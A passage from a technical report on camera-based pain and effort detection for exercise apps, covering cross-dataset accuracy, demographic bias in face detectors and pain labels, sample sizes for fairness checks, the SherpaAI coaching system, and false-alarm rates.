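| Intensive-care patients, parted lips | Accuracy | 69% | 39% (OpenFace) |
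| Intensive-care patients, dropped jaw | Accuracy | 65% | 41% (OpenFace) |

The heat and shoulder results come from Prajod, Huber and André. Their shoulder model's plain accuracy fell from 83% on new shoulder patients to 59% on the heat volunteers. It flagged 90% of the painful images but also 72% of the painless ones. Their heat model's accuracy fell only from 70% on heat volunteers to 67% on shoulder patients.

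Closed eyes explain much of the failure. In the shoulder recordings, people mostly closed their eyes when it hurt. Many BioVid volunteers kept their eyes shut for most of the experiment, whether or not the heat was painful, and sedated patients do the same. A lifter who closes their eyes to concentrate would probably also be misjudged as being in pain.

Dai, Broekens and Truong (2019), in *Real-time pain detection in facial expressions for health robotics*, give the most detailed account of such a failure. They wanted a pain detector for a physiotherapy robot and began with a classifier trained on the shoulder recordings. It was 85% accurate when tested on frames of people who were also in the training data. When the researchers tried it live on their own faces, it classified every facial movement as pain. The painless faces in its training data were neutral, so it had learned to detect movement.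 After they added thousands of photographs of other expressions, such as happiness, sadness and anger, labelled as not pain, the live version became more robust.

They then tested this improved version on 20 BioVid volunteers. It flagged 57% of the clips with the strongest heat, but also 42% of the painless clips and 41% of the clips with the mildest pain. Requiring five pain frames in a row cut false alarms to 28% and detections to 39%. For some volunteers, it detected no pain at any level. The 88.4% that the abstract reports as accuracy is the precision for pain (the share of frames the model labeled as pain that were pain), and it comes from the training datasets.

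Dai and colleagues also trained neural networks on the mixed data. The networks scored 97% to 99% in the usual tests but classified every posed pain face as painless, with 90% confidence. The researchers concluded that the networks had learned how 25 particular patients look in pain. The change here was from real to posed pain. An app trained on posed photographs would face the opposite change, so its maker should test it on people who are really in pain.

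Pain models do sometimes transfer to new settings. In *Cross-Database Evaluation of Pain Recognition from Facial Video*, Saxen, Al-Hamadi and colleagues found that performance held up when they trained on one laboratory dataset of induced pain and tested on another, and that combining the two improved it. In *Faces of Experimental Pain*, Prajod, Schiller and colleagues (2024) used a network trained on heat pain to extract facial features for a model of electrical pain. The model scored 59% on the validation volunteers, against 40% for the organisers' baseline. However, it still had to be trained on 41 people who had received the electrical stimulation. Judging by its published scores, it also recognised only two of the 12 painless clips.

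### Wards, gyms and difficult faces

Nerella, Bihorac and colleagues (2020) tested OpenFace outside the laboratory in *Facial Action Unit Detection on ICU Data for Pain Assessment*, using video of 13 intensive-care patients. They compared its output with human labels for parted lips and a dropped jaw, the two movements that followed effort most closely in the cycling studies. Over the whole dataset, OpenFace was right about parted lips 51% of the time. The published counts suggest that the lips were parted in 59% of the images, so always answering "parted" would have been right more often. Nerella and colleagues attribute the errors to breathing equipment, changing light and the angle of the face. A different network, trained on intensive-care images from other patients, did much better, as the table shows.

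Even those figures cover only the clearer footage, because the researchers kept just 55,085 of 151,947 images, those that human labellers found clear and mostly agreed on. In *Learning Pain from Action Unit Combinations*, which trained on shoulder patients and tested on people with cancer, poor light and video quality left only about 600 of 1,290 twenty-second clips fit for pain analysis. An accuracy figure doesn't cover discarded footage, so researchers also need to report the share of time in which the system gave an estimate.

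No exercise study described so far trained an effort model in a laboratory and then tested it unchanged in a commercial gym. The evidence on particular difficulties is also patchy:

| Difficulty | What researchers found |
|---|---|
| Smiling | Kreis and colleagues' R² fell from 0.95 to 0.92 when they added people who smiled, but only with shuffled frames |
| Talking | No separate error figure; Dai and colleagues' first model took any facial movement for pain |
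| Head turns | No separate error figure; Nerella and colleagues name the angle of the face as one cause of OpenFace's errors |
| Masks | AUROC of 0.82 on patients with the lower face covered, after training on such patients |
| Glasses | No error figure; Timme and Brand excluded people who depended on them |
| Poor light | About half of the clips of cancer patients unusable |

The mask result varied widely between patients. For nine of the 12 who showed pain, the model trained only on sedated patients had an AUROC of 0.96 or more. For the other three it was 0.85, 0.50 and 0.28, and a score below 0.5 means the model tended to rate painless moments above painful ones. Pain took up a smaller share of these three patients' recordings than of the other nine's, which may partly explain their lower scores. The first face-tracking program the researchers tried also failed on masked faces, so they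 had to switch to another.

### A test a buyer can ask for

The procedure below is for an effort model, but it also works for pain if self-reported pain replaces the effort rating. A vendor who has the recordings can run most of it in a few days.

1. Fix every choice before the test, including the smoothing window, the action units, the thresholds and the rules for excluding people. The developer may use only the training people to make these choices.

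2. Hold out whole people, so that nobody in the test has a single frame in the training data. Small datasets can rotate, with each person taking a turn in the test. Lin and colleagues prefer to hold out a fifth of the people at a time, because larger groups of strangers show better how much results vary. Keep the people with blank faces, beards and glasses in the test, and count the time when the system gives no estimate.

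3. Hold out whole sites. Train on recordings from two gyms and test in a third, with its own lighting and cameras and no adjustment. Ask some participants to smile, talk, turn their heads and put on a mask, both at rest and during hard sets. Use the hardware that customers will have. Kreis and colleagues' software needed 25 frames a second and managed 4.5, and at that speed a 49-frame average covers 11 seconds instead of two.

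4. If the app calibrates to each user, report the first session separately from the later ones, and calibrate and test on different days.

5. Report the error for each person, not just the average. The useful figures are the median, the worst tenth, and the share of people for whom a constant guess would have been closer. The number of people matters more than the number of frames. If the system works for all 30 people in a test, it could still fail for about one in ten of the wider population (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Errors by skin tone, age and sex need larger groups and a separate check.

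6. Run the simple rivals on the same people. These are the average rating from the training data, the time since the exercise began, and heart rate alone, converted to a rating with a line fitted to the training people.

Kreis and colleagues could have run the heart-rate comparison, since a chest strap recorded each participant's pulse once a second, but did not publish it. Heart rate may do badly in a test this short, which would be a good argument for a camera. The vendor should then test heart rate and face together. If the combination is no closer to people's ratings than heart rate alone, the buyer can use a chest strap instead of a camera.

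## Checking errors by skin tone, age and sex

A model can do well on new people on average and still do badly for one group of them. Suppose a vendor tests a pain model on 90 people with light skin and 10 with dark skin, each with the same number of painful sets. If the model catches 85% of painful sets in the first group and 45% in the second, its overall sensitivity is 81%. Readers can see the gap only if the vendor also reports sensitivity for each group.

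Gaps in accuracy between groups can come from the choice of people to film, software that can't find some faces, poor measurement of facial movements, or the judgement of whoever labelled the pain. The remedy depends on the cause. More training data for the pain model, for example, won't help a user whose face the detector never finds.

### Who is in the training data

*Female, white, 27?* (Pahl, Rieger and colleagues, 2022) examines nine datasets that researchers use to train and test action-unit software. The datasets contain just over a million frames of 526 people. About 71% of the frames show people between 20 and 30. Euro-Americans appear in 62% of the frames, Asians in 16%, African-Americans in 11% and Hispanics in 11%.

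Men and women appear about equally often in the data, but some combinations of traits can still be underrepresented. One model that Pahl and colleagues tested, NISL2020, was trained to detect action units on data from 67 people, only two of whom were African-American women.

None of the effort studies described earlier is known to have filmed anyone over 40 during exercise, so a developer can't use their data to check an effort model on 65-year-old rowers.

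*Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (2025) groups people using the Fitzpatrick scale, six skin types that dermatologists use to judge skin cancer risk. It merges these into light (I and II), medium (III and IV) and dark (V and VI). It calls skin tone an imperfect proxy for race, which nobody can determine reliably from a picture. For a camera, skin tone is a more direct measure than race because it changes how much light reaches the sensor. Face shape may matter too, so a developer should record skin tone and ask people how they describe their ethnicity. Recording either may need legal permission.

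### Whose faces the software finds

*SynPAIN*, whose lead author is Babak Taati, presents 10,710 artificial face images. Each invented person has one neutral picture and one with an expression, either pain or something else, such as talking or laughing. The set has roughly equal numbers of men and women, of young and old adults (20 to 35 and 75 to 93), and of five ethnic groups. Taati's team ran a commercial program, FaceReader 9.1, on every image and counted how often it found no face and so gave no action units:

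| Group | No reading, all images | No reading, pain expressions |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 11.4% | 29.9% |
| South Asian | 6.0% | 17.1% |
| Middle Eastern | 2.2% | 7.9% |
| White | 1.0% | 3.6% |
| East Asian | 0.8% | 3.3% |

The program failed most often on the expressions it would need to read. It also failed more often on older faces than on young ones (6.8% against 1.2%) and more often on men than on women (6.6% against 2.0%). Among groups defined by both ethnicity and sex, the failure rate was highest for Black men, at 18.8%, compared with 4.8% for Black women.

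These failures can badly distort a pain system's results. If a model catches 80% of pain expressions whenever it gets a reading, then with the failure rates in the table it would catch 77% on White faces and 56% on Black faces. A vendor who tests only on faces that the software found would report 80% for both groups.

An image generator drew the faces from text prompts, which limits what we can conclude from the figures. Nobody in the images was in pain, and the generator may draw some groups less realistically than others. The prompts mostly specified ethnicity by nationality, such as "Nigerian" or "Dutch". Nobody measured skin tone, so the team's explanation that skin tone caused the failures is an inference. The women's faces were also less varied than the men's, and near-copies add little information. However, the images are sharp and almost all frontal, and the prompts excluded glasses,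 hats and hands, so FaceReader could easily fail more often in a gym. The table is a good reason to test FaceReader on real people, but we can't use it to predict the failure rate in any particular gym.

The same problem has occurred with real people and different software. NISL2020 relies on a face detector called MTCNN, which found 48.8% of African-American faces and 95.1% of other faces in Pahl and colleagues' test recordings. Most of the missed faces came from one dataset with soft lighting and a dark blue background. There, the detector found African-American women in 20% of frames and African-American men in 7%, but every other group in more than 98%. In a dataset with better light and a bright background, it found 86% of African-American faces and 94% of Euro-American ones.

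Pahl and colleagues also showed that scoring a model only on the faces that the detector finds can hide this failure. Scored that way, NISL2020 had an average F1 of 0.54 for African-Americans and 0.64 for Asians. When the researchers counted every missed face as an error, the scores fell to 0.18 and 0.62.

One suspected cause of the missed faces is low contrast between face and background, though the two datasets also differ in other ways. Boosting the contrast with software did not recover enough of these faces, so it would be better to fix the lighting and the wall behind the user. This is probably the cheapest improvement a gym could make.

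### Skin colour and facial movement

Software that finds every face may not measure them all equally well. Real people never make exactly the same expression, so researchers who want to isolate skin colour use computer-generated faces. In *Exploring Biases in Facial Expression Analysis using Synthetic Faces*, Raina, Monares and colleagues created male faces with "European" and "African" shapes, each in a light and a dark version. They moved one action unit at a time by the same amount on each version, then ran a pain model trained on the UNBC-McMaster shoulder recordings.

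MTCNN sometimes missed the dark faces here too, or drew the box in the wrong place, so the researchers reused the box from the light version of each face. Several action-unit scores then changed with skin colour alone, but not all in the same direction. With both face shapes, the model gave the dark version lower scores for tightened eyelids (AU7) and higher scores for a raised upper lip (AU10). PSPI adds those two movements together, so these opposite errors could nearly cancel out, and a developer who compares only average PSPI between groups might miss both.

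The evidence is limited because the 224 images amount to one face of each shape in two shades. *Exploring the Racial Bias in Pain Detection with a Computer Vision Model* also reports a mixed result. Its model was trained mostly on White faces but detected some movements more easily on African faces.

Pahl and colleagues' tests on real people also gave mixed results. OpenFace's average F1 was highest for African-Americans, at 0.45, compared with 0.37 for Euro-Americans, 0.30 for Asians and 0.28 for Hispanics, though the last two groups had only seven people each. A group's share of the training data is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will work for that group, so buyers need the error measured for each one.

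The F1 score depends on how often a facial movement occurs, so two groups can have different scores even if the software detects the same share of movements and raises false alarms at the same rate in both. Comparing sensitivity and specificity avoids this problem.

### Older faces

Skin wrinkles, folds and loses elasticity with age. A permanent crease between the brows can look like a lowered brow, and loose skin around the eyes can hide real muscle tightening. A stroke can also weaken one side of the face, making expressions lopsided.

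Asgarian, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations and Biases in Facial Landmark Detection*, tested software that places points on the eyes, nose and mouth. Taati's team had already found that such software did worse on the frontal faces of older people with cognitive impairment. Asgarian and colleagues compared seven programs on 44 cognitively healthy older adults and 42 care-home residents with dementia, filmed at rest and while a physiotherapist moved them to find painful areas.

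An image counted as a success if the average error was within 5% of the face's diagonal, or about a centimetre on a face measuring 20 cm corner to corner. On frontal images, the seven programs averaged 80% success on the healthy group and 64% on the group with dementia. Every program did worse on people with dementia, by 8 to 22 percentage points. The gaps were generally larger for the mouth, eyes and nose than for the jaw and brows.

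Part of the gap may be due to age and frailty rather than dementia. *SynPAIN* describes what appears to be the same set of recordings, in which the people with dementia were on average about seven years older than those without (82.5 against 75.5).

Errors in action units also grow with age. Pahl and colleagues tested OpenFace and NISL2020 on different recordings and movements, so the two columns below are not comparable with each other:

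| Age | OpenFace average F1 (people) | NISL2020 average F1 (people) |
|---|---|---|
| 15–24 | 0.37 (96) | 0.62 (166) |
| 25–34 | 0.38 (34) | 0.60 (219) |
| 35–44 | 0.31 (4) | 0.57 (23) |
| 45–54 | 0.30 (2) | 0.30 (9) |
| 55–64 | 0.14 (1) | 0.22 (9) |
| 65–74 | 0.06 (1) | 0.36 (5) |

The steep decline with age is uncertain because no age band above 45 has more than nine people. Many of the older people in the NISL2020 test also come from the UNBC-McMaster recordings, which have poor image quality. NISL2020 scored only 0.27 on that dataset as a whole, so some of the apparent effect of age may be due to image quality.

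Glasses, which many older people need, caused trouble too. OpenFace's F1 for raised cheeks was 0.49 without glasses and 0.31 with them.

Lautenbacher, Hassan and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic coding of facial expressions of pain*, avoided the difference in video quality by filming 40 healthy adults in the same laboratory during painful heat. Half were aged 20 to 39 and half 40 to 65. Averaged over 20 action units, an older version of FaceReader detected 36% of the movements that trained coders saw, and the coders confirmed 43% of its detections. The share of correct detections was significantly lower for the older group, whose average age was only 52. No other differences between the age groups were significant.

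Both groups were easier to assess than ordinary users, because the researchers had excluded 44 people whose faces did not react reliably to the heat and 17 who wore glasses or had hair over their faces.

### Reading a pulse from the skin

Skin colour affects remote photoplethysmography (rPPG) more directly than it affects measurements of expression. Each heartbeat pushes blood into the skin, where it absorbs a little more light and changes the colour of the cheeks by an amount too small to see. A camera can detect this change by averaging over thousands of pixels.

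Hasegawa, Hayashi and Miura, in *Fatigue Estimation using Facial Expression features and Remote-PPG Signal*, describe a typical version. The software averages the red, green and blue values of the cheeks in each frame and divides each by its own average over about 1.6 seconds, which removes the steady colour of the skin. It then combines the results, R, G and B, into two signals:

X = 3R − 2G

Y = 1.5R + G − 1.5B

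A filter keeps only changes that repeat between 40 and 240 times a minute, the range of a human pulse. The pulse signal is X − αY, where α is the spread of X divided by the spread of Y. Glare from the skin's surface affects both X and Y, so the subtraction cancels much of it.

Eleven students sat still for a minute at a time while a finger sensor recorded their pulse. After the researchers discarded extreme values, the heart rate estimated from video was usable, with an average error of about 4 beats a minute under ceiling lights and 5 with a lamp in front of the face. Even in these good conditions, the video estimates of breathing rate and of an index of heart-rate variability, which some developers use to infer fatigue, were of little use. Their correlations with the finger sensor's readings were 0.10 or less.

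Darker skin should make the pulse harder to read, because melanin, the pigment that darkens skin, absorbs light on its way to the blood vessels and again on its way out. This makes the colour change smaller, while the camera's electronic noise stays the same. The formulas above also use the same weights for everyone. Hasegawa and colleagues give no breakdown by skin tone, so their error of 4 to 5 beats per minute can't be assumed to apply to dark skin. A buyer should ask for the error in beats per minute for each skin-tone group.

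Movement is the other problem, and the filter can't solve it. A cyclist who pedals 90 times a minute may bob their head 90 or 180 times a minute, and both rates are within the range of a normal pulse. So is the rate of a runner's steps. Hasegawa and colleagues had some students shake their heads or look around during recording, but didn't use the finger sensor in those sessions, so they couldn't measure the error in heart rate.

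Pulse features were used to distinguish recordings made before several hours of study or other work from those made after. With training on seated students, accuracy was 73% when the students kept still and 69% when they moved their heads. These tests covered mild movement and mental tiredness, not exercise. For use during exercise, a vendor should compare the camera with a chest-strap heart monitor while people of each skin tone work out.

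### Who judged the pain

A model trained on observers' ratings copies the observers' mistakes. In *Seeing No Pain*, Mende-Siedlecki, Lin and colleagues (2021) showed 635 participants across four experiments computer-generated male faces that changed from neutral to a full expression in small steps. At each step, participants said whether the face was in pain. They needed a stronger expression to see pain on Black faces than on White ones. The same gap appeared for sadness, but not for anger, fear or happiness. Participants with a larger gap in seeing pain also tended to have a larger gap in how much pain-relieving cream they prescribed.

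In *Assessing the speed and spontaneity of racial bias in pain perception* (Mende-Siedlecki, Goharzad and colleagues, 2022), participants perceived pain differently in faces that were identical except for skin tone, even after seeing them for only 33 milliseconds. The gap was clearest for ambiguous expressions, which are the ones a coaching app most needs to get right. Giving participants a second task at the same time made no difference, which suggests that the gap doesn't depend on deliberate reasoning about who feels pain.

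Recruiting a more diverse panel of observers may not fix this. In *What factors fuel racial bias in pain perception and treatment?*, a meta-analysis of 40 experiments, Black and White observers both tended to see pain less readily on Black faces. *Racial biases, facial trustworthiness, and resting heart rate variability* reports a similar disparity in Europe. In *Race and gender biases in assessing pain intensity and medication needs*, Chinese observers rated the pain of East Asian people lower than that of others, even after the researchers adjusted for how much pain the faces showed.

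Trawalter, Hoffman and Waytz (2012), in *Racial Bias in Perceptions of Others' Pain*, found that people, including registered nurses, assumed that Black people feel less pain than White people. They trace this assumption to ideas about status and hardship. In National Football League injury reports, teams rated injured Black players as more likely to play in the next game than injured White players. Trawalter and colleagues think the same assumption may explain this difference, though the players' injuries could have differed in other ways.

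Findings on sex are less consistent. *International perspective on healthcare provider gender bias in musculoskeletal pain management* found that clinicians more often see women's pain as exaggerated, emotional or less credible, although one study in the review found the opposite. *Medical student perceptions of gender and pain* reviewed nine studies, two of which found that students rated women's pain lower than men's in otherwise identical cases.

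Observers in *An Eye Tracking Investigation of Pain Decoding* gave higher pain ratings to videos of older adults with dementia than to videos of younger adults. The videos showed different people, so the older adults may simply have been expressing more pain.

Biased labels can make a biased model pass a fairness check. Suppose two groups each report pain in 100 sets. Observers label 80 of these sets as painful in one group and 70 in the other, and the model reproduces the observers' labels perfectly. Its sensitivity is 100% in both groups when measured against the observers' labels, but 80% and 70% when measured against the self-reports.

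The check therefore needs each person's own rating wherever they can give one. FACS coders have less room for bias than casual observers because they grade visible movements rather than pain. But none of these experiments tested trained coders on matched faces of different skin tones, and a faint fold may be harder for anyone to see in poor light.

### Women and men in the shoulder recordings

Green, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Fairness of Machine Learning Algorithms for Pain Detection*, trained four models on the UNBC-McMaster recordings of 13 women and 12 men. The task was to tell frames with a PSPI of 0 from frames with any higher score. Their published counts of right and wrong answers give these figures:

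| Model | Accuracy, men | Accuracy, women | Sensitivity, men | Sensitivity, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 98.3% | 97.9% | 94.8% | 97.4% |
| Image network (ResNet-50) | 96.9% | 95.9% | 85.5% | 93.5% |
| Linear support vector machine | 95.3% | 94.8% | 83.0% | 90.6% |
| Non-linear support vector machine | 97.3% | 97.0% | 81.4% | 90.5% |

All four models were slightly more accurate on men but missed more of the men's pain. This can happen because only 11% of the men's test frames showed pain, against 23% of the women's, so accuracy on men depends mostly on the painless frames. The non-linear support vector machine had the smallest accuracy gap but the largest sensitivity gap, so whether it was the fairest or the least fair model depends on the measure used.

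Green and colleagues used seven fairness measures, and no model scored best on all of them. One measure, demographic parity, requires the software to flag pain equally often in women and men. That would be the wrong target here because women showed pain in twice as large a share of frames, so a perfect model would flag them twice as often, as the vision transformer very nearly did. For a coaching app, equal sensitivity and specificity are better targets.

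The exact percentages won't carry over to new users because each person's frames appear in both the training and test data. The same leak inflated the results of Kreis and colleagues' effort model. With only 12 men, one or two unusual faces could also produce much of the gap.

*SynPAIN* reports a sex difference in the same direction for an existing pain model, which had been trained on the shoulder recordings and on video of older adults. On synthetic faces, the model's AUROC was 0.75 for women and 0.67 for men, and 0.73 for young faces and 0.66 for old ones. Differences between ethnic groups were smaller, from 0.67 for South Asian faces to 0.72 for Middle Eastern ones, although among the older faces the AUROC for East Asian people was only 0.62. Women made up 74 of the 95 older adults whose recordings had pain labels, which may have helped the model learn women's faces.

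### How many people the check needs

A subgroup figure is useful only if enough people stand behind it. Suppose a vendor expects a sensitivity of 80% and wants to know it to within 5 percentage points either way, with 95% confidence. If every painful episode came from a different person, the number needed in each group would be:

n = 1.96² × 0.8 × (1 − 0.8) / 0.05² ≈ 246

It is easier to get several episodes from each person, but they are not independent. If the model misses one of a man's grimaces because he has a heavy brow or a still face, it will probably miss his others. The usual correction multiplies n by

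1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of episodes per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's episodes. With ten episodes each and a correlation of 0.3, the multiplier is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The group then needs about 910 painful episodes, which means 91 people.

The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, and the vendor should estimate the real figure from its own data. It could well be higher, because Picard and colleagues found that the strength of a facial response to heat depended mostly on the person. If the correlation were 0.6, the group would need about 1,574 episodes from 158 people.

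Collecting more episodes from the same people soon stops helping. At a correlation of 0.3, at least about 74 people (0.3 × 246) are needed, however many episodes each contributes. A group of 25 people with ten painful episodes each, which would be large for this field, gives a margin of plus or minus 9 to 10 points, so the true figure behind a reported 80% could be 71% or 89%.

Comparing two groups takes more people than measuring one. If each group's figure has a margin of 5 points, the difference between them has a margin of about 7, so a true gap of 5 points could go undetected. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 80% and 70%, the vendor needs about 290 independent painful episodes in each group. If each person contributes ten episodes, and episodes from the same person have a correlation of 0.3, that means about 109 people in each group.

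Three skin-tone groups, three age bands and two sexes make 18 combinations, so testing 91 people in each would require 1,638 people. A more realistic plan is to recruit 273 people, with 91 in each skin-tone group, 91 in each age band, and nearly equal numbers of men and women. That is enough to measure each trait separately, and if the results for any combination are poor, the vendor can recruit more people with those traits.

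For each group, the vendor should also report specificity, the share of time without a reading, and the number of people. For an effort model, it should report the average error and whether the model overestimates or underestimates. A model that underestimates women's effort by one point and overestimates men's by one point has the same mean absolute error for both, but the app would push the women too hard.

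### What each remedy costs

Collecting more data from neglected groups may not be enough to close the gap. Taati's team trained a pain model from scratch on a balanced mix of the synthetic faces and tested it on others. Its AUROC was 0.76 for young faces and 0.69 for old ones. Training only on old faces lowered the score for old faces to 0.64. Training only on men gave 0.57 for men, while training only on women gave 0.75 for men. These odd results may reflect quirks of the image generator, but they are a reason not to assume that a separate model for each group will work best.

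Preparing training data can also unbalance it. Green and colleagues began with 14,413 training images of men and 14,606 of women. They then created extra pain images by blending existing ones, so that pain would be as common as no pain. Because there were more pain images of women to blend, the totals became 20,630 for men and 27,384 for women. Developers should therefore count the groups again after every step.

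Retraining on the affected group has had similar results. When Asgarian and colleagues retrained landmark programs on older adults, results improved for people with and without dementia, but the gap between the two groups remained. Retraining is also slow because someone has to mark dozens of points on each face by hand.

**Synthetic faces.** The synthetic faces in *SynPAIN* cost less than $800 to generate. When Taati's team added its 2,895 older faces to the real training data and tested on real older adults, AUROC barely changed, from 0.775 to 0.778. Average precision, which reflects how many of a model's alarms are correct as its threshold is lowered, rose from 0.345 to 0.369, where random guessing would score about 0.125. That gain was statistically significant but small. For people with dementia, who could benefit most, average precision rose but AUROC fell slightly, from 0.787 to 0.778.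 Synthetic faces are worth trying as training data, but the final test still needs real people.

A developer can set a separate threshold for the group whose pain the model misses, lowering the pain score that triggers an alert. This needs no retraining, but it produces more false alarms. With the AUROCs of 0.75 for women and 0.67 for men, suppose the scores for painful and painless faces in each group follow bell curves of equal width. To catch 80% of painful faces in both groups, the software would wrongly flag about 46% of the women's painless faces and 59% of the men's.

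Separate thresholds would also require data on each user's sex, or on their skin tone or age if the error gaps are between those groups. Users may refuse to provide this data, and some people fit no category well. Separate thresholds don't help when the software can't find a face.

A personal baseline, which compares a user's face with their own resting face, corrects for permanent creases without sorting people into groups. FaceReader gave the neutral *SynPAIN* faces an average PSPI of 2.9, when they should have scored close to 0. Subtracting a resting score would remove much of that error.

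Comparing each face with a neutral picture of the same person doesn't solve everything, since the existing pain model that did worse on old faces and on men already does this. It also requires the user to provide a photograph at rest, and the company to store that photograph or take a new one each time.

Before any of these, a gym should improve its lighting and use a plain, bright background. It should then test several face detectors on its own members. When the software still can't find a face, the app should show "no reading" and ask the member for a rating. If it shows a pain score of 0, the people whose faces it finds least often will seem to have no pain.

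## Acting on an estimate during a workout

When a coaching app does get a reading, it can display the score, ask the user a question, suggest a rest, end the set or add weight. A wrong score does little harm if the app only displays it, but it can injure someone if the app uses it to add weight. SherpaAI chooses what to do automatically, and its developers describe every step from the photograph of a face to the spoken instruction.

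### From a photograph to an instruction

Agarwal and colleagues trained SherpaAI's three-level pain classifier on the Delaware photographs of posed pain, and it classified 79.3% of that dataset's test images correctly. In their test room, it matched people's own pain ratings 76% of the time.

The 76% is the more relevant figure, but it is hard to interpret. Agarwal and colleagues don't publish how many people or ratings it covers, or how many ratings fell at each level. A buyer therefore can't work out what a system would score by always giving the most common answer, or the sensitivity for high pain, which a safety feature depends on.

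The language model that plans the coaching receives the pain label along with two others. The fatigue label is applied when the user's voice has changed by more than 60% since the start of the session, a threshold the researchers chose after a pilot with five people. The heart rate label is below, within or above a target zone. In one published example, the user has done nine biceps curls with a loose upper arm, heart rate is on target, fatigue is present and pain is "Medium". The model must respond in 15 words or fewer. Advice to fix the elbow, to rest or to push through one more repetition would all fit that description. The example doesn't include where the pain is or whether it was there before the session.

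The main safeguard is a set of written instructions for the language model to act as a cautious fitness professional, avoid medical advice, and prefer rest or lower intensity when there are signs such as a high heart rate or fatigue. No separate program checks the advice before the user hears it, and Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that a commercial product would need one.

Three certified trainers rated 30 pieces of the system's advice on a scale of 1 to 5, giving it 4.72 for safety, 4.35 for appropriateness and 3.87 for timeliness. But they judged each piece against the labels that the software had produced. If the classifier labels a painful set "Low", a trainer would probably rate encouragement as safe because it is a sensible response to that label. The ratings therefore test the language model but not the pain classifier.

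Spoken advice arrives an average of 1.37 seconds after the camera captures the moment, and one time in twenty it takes more than 2.3 seconds. By then, a lifter can be halfway through the next repetition. Generating the words and the speech takes about 1.27 seconds of the average delay, so a "stop" signal should be a recorded sound that ordinary software can play without waiting for the language model.

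### What the user study measured

Agarwal and colleagues tested SherpaAI on 25 people aged 18 to 30. In each of two sessions, participants spent ten minutes on a treadmill, then did lunges, curls, planks and yoga. SherpaAI coached them throughout one session. In the other, an assistant introduced each exercise and then left them to do it on their own, although they could look things up on their phones.

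People enjoyed the SherpaAI session more, rating it 6.33 out of 7 against 5.10. They were less bored and less frustrated, and after the treadmill they felt less tired. The researchers didn't measure injuries, strength or fitness.

Even if the study had counted injuries, it would have been far too small to show a difference. The best available comparison is the injury rate among users of Freeletics, a phone app for bodyweight workouts. Hertel, Hochrein and colleagues (2022), in *Injury incidence and specific injury patterns in app-based bodyweight training (Freeletics)*, surveyed 3,668 users and calculated 4.57 injuries per 1,000 hours of training, counting any injury that stopped someone training for at least a day. At that rate, 25 one-hour sessions would produce about 0.1 injuries.

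The study also does not show that reading faces helped. SherpaAI counted repetitions, corrected form and offered encouragement as well, and the researchers never ran it with the pain classifier switched off. They did estimate the separate effects of adjusting intensity, motivating people and correcting form, but pain was only one of several signals that could change the intensity.

One participant liked how hard the session was, and said that whenever they felt too tired to go on, the voice told them to slow down or rest, or told them they could do it. Encouragement to continue is the opposite of advice to ease off. Either may help someone who is merely tired, but encouragement is the wrong response to harmful pain. The stated aim of SherpaAI's adjustments was to push users "out of their comfort zone".

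Agarwal and colleagues say that distinguishing harmful strain from useful exertion is a critical, unaddressed challenge and a significant barrier to real-world use. They plan to develop safety protocols with physical therapists and sports scientists.

### Why most alarms will be false

Even a more accurate camera could raise mostly false alarms, because harmful pain is rare. Suppose it occurs in 2% of sets, and a camera detects it with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. In 1,000 sets, 20 involve harmful pain, and the camera flags 16 of them. It also flags a fifth of the other 980, which is 196 false alarms. Only 16 of the 212 alarms, or 7.5%, are correct.

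In general, if *p* is the share of sets with harmful pain:

share of alarms that are right = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

The table keeps sensitivity at 80% and varies the other two numbers, again for 1,000 sets:

| Sets with harmful pain | Specificity | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | 16 | 196 | 7.5% |
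| 20 | 95% | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| 20 | 99% | 16 | 10 | 62% |
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 | 200 | 0.8% |
| 2 | 95% | 1.6 | 50 | 3% |
| 2 | 99% | 1.6 | 10 | 14% |

The 2% is an assumption, since nobody has measured how often harmful pain occurs in gym sets. The 80% sensitivity and specificity are also generous. Dai and colleagues' detector reached 57% sensitivity and 58% specificity on volunteers in a heat-pain experiment. At those rates, 1,000 sets would produce about 11 true alarms and 412 false ones.

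Checking more often produces more false alarms. An app that checks the face every ten seconds makes 240 checks in a 40-minute session. If the user is never in pain, it would raise about 2.4 false alarms per session at 99% specificity and 48 at 80%, which is more than one a minute. To limit false alarms to one in every ten sessions, the app would need a specificity of about 99.96%.

Requiring several pain readings in a row would remove brief glitches, but a lifter's grimace can last through the final repetitions of a hard set and still trigger a false alarm. In Dai and colleagues' test, the requirement cut correct detections about as much as false alarms.

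The Freeletics injury rate works out at one injury in about 330 forty-minute sessions. Over those sessions, an app with 99% specificity would raise nearly 800 false alarms. Injury is an imperfect proxy for harmful pain, because some injuries give no warning and some harmful pain ends before it causes an injury. But false alarms outnumber injuries by so much that no plausible correction would change the conclusion that an app can treat an alarm from the face as, at most, a reason to ask the user.

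### What each mistake costs

If the app misses harmful pain, the lifter is no worse off than without it, unless they were relying on it to warn them. Injuries vary widely in severity. Among the injured Freeletics users, 57% were back in training within a week, but 15% were out for more than 30 days. When Hertel and colleagues asked what might have prevented injuries, 35% of respondents chose better technique and 12% chose fewer repetitions or less training. Those are users' opinions, but they suggest that correcting form may prevent more injuries than reading faces.

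Each needless stop loses the user one set. If 2% of sets are harmful and the app is 80% accurate, then in 1,000 sets an app that stopped at every alarm would end 196 harmless sets and 16 harmful ones, or about 12 harmless sets for each harmful one. That could still be worthwhile, because an injury can easily make the user miss more than 12 sets. However, this assumes that stopping at the alarm always prevents the injury. If stopping works only one time in ten, the app would end more than 120 harmless sets for each injury it prevented, and the user would probably have switched the alarm off by then.

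Needless stopping is more serious in rehabilitation, because the exercise is the treatment and can hurt without doing harm. *Should exercises be painful in the management of chronic musculoskeletal pain?* (Smith, Hendrick and colleagues, 2017) pooled seven trials with 385 participants. Exercise that was allowed to hurt relieved pain slightly better than pain-free exercise in the first three months, with no clear difference later. *Effectiveness of painful versus nonpainful exercise on pain intensity* (Tran, Gibbs and colleagues, 2025) updated that review with 16 trials and found no difference at any stage.

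The evidence in the newer review is weak because all 16 trials had a high risk of bias and the margins of error are wide enough to allow a real difference in either direction. The participants also had long-standing pain and were following a treatment programme, so the results don't apply to a sudden sharp pain in a healthy lifter's shoulder. They do show that an app shouldn't assume a patient in pain has to stop.

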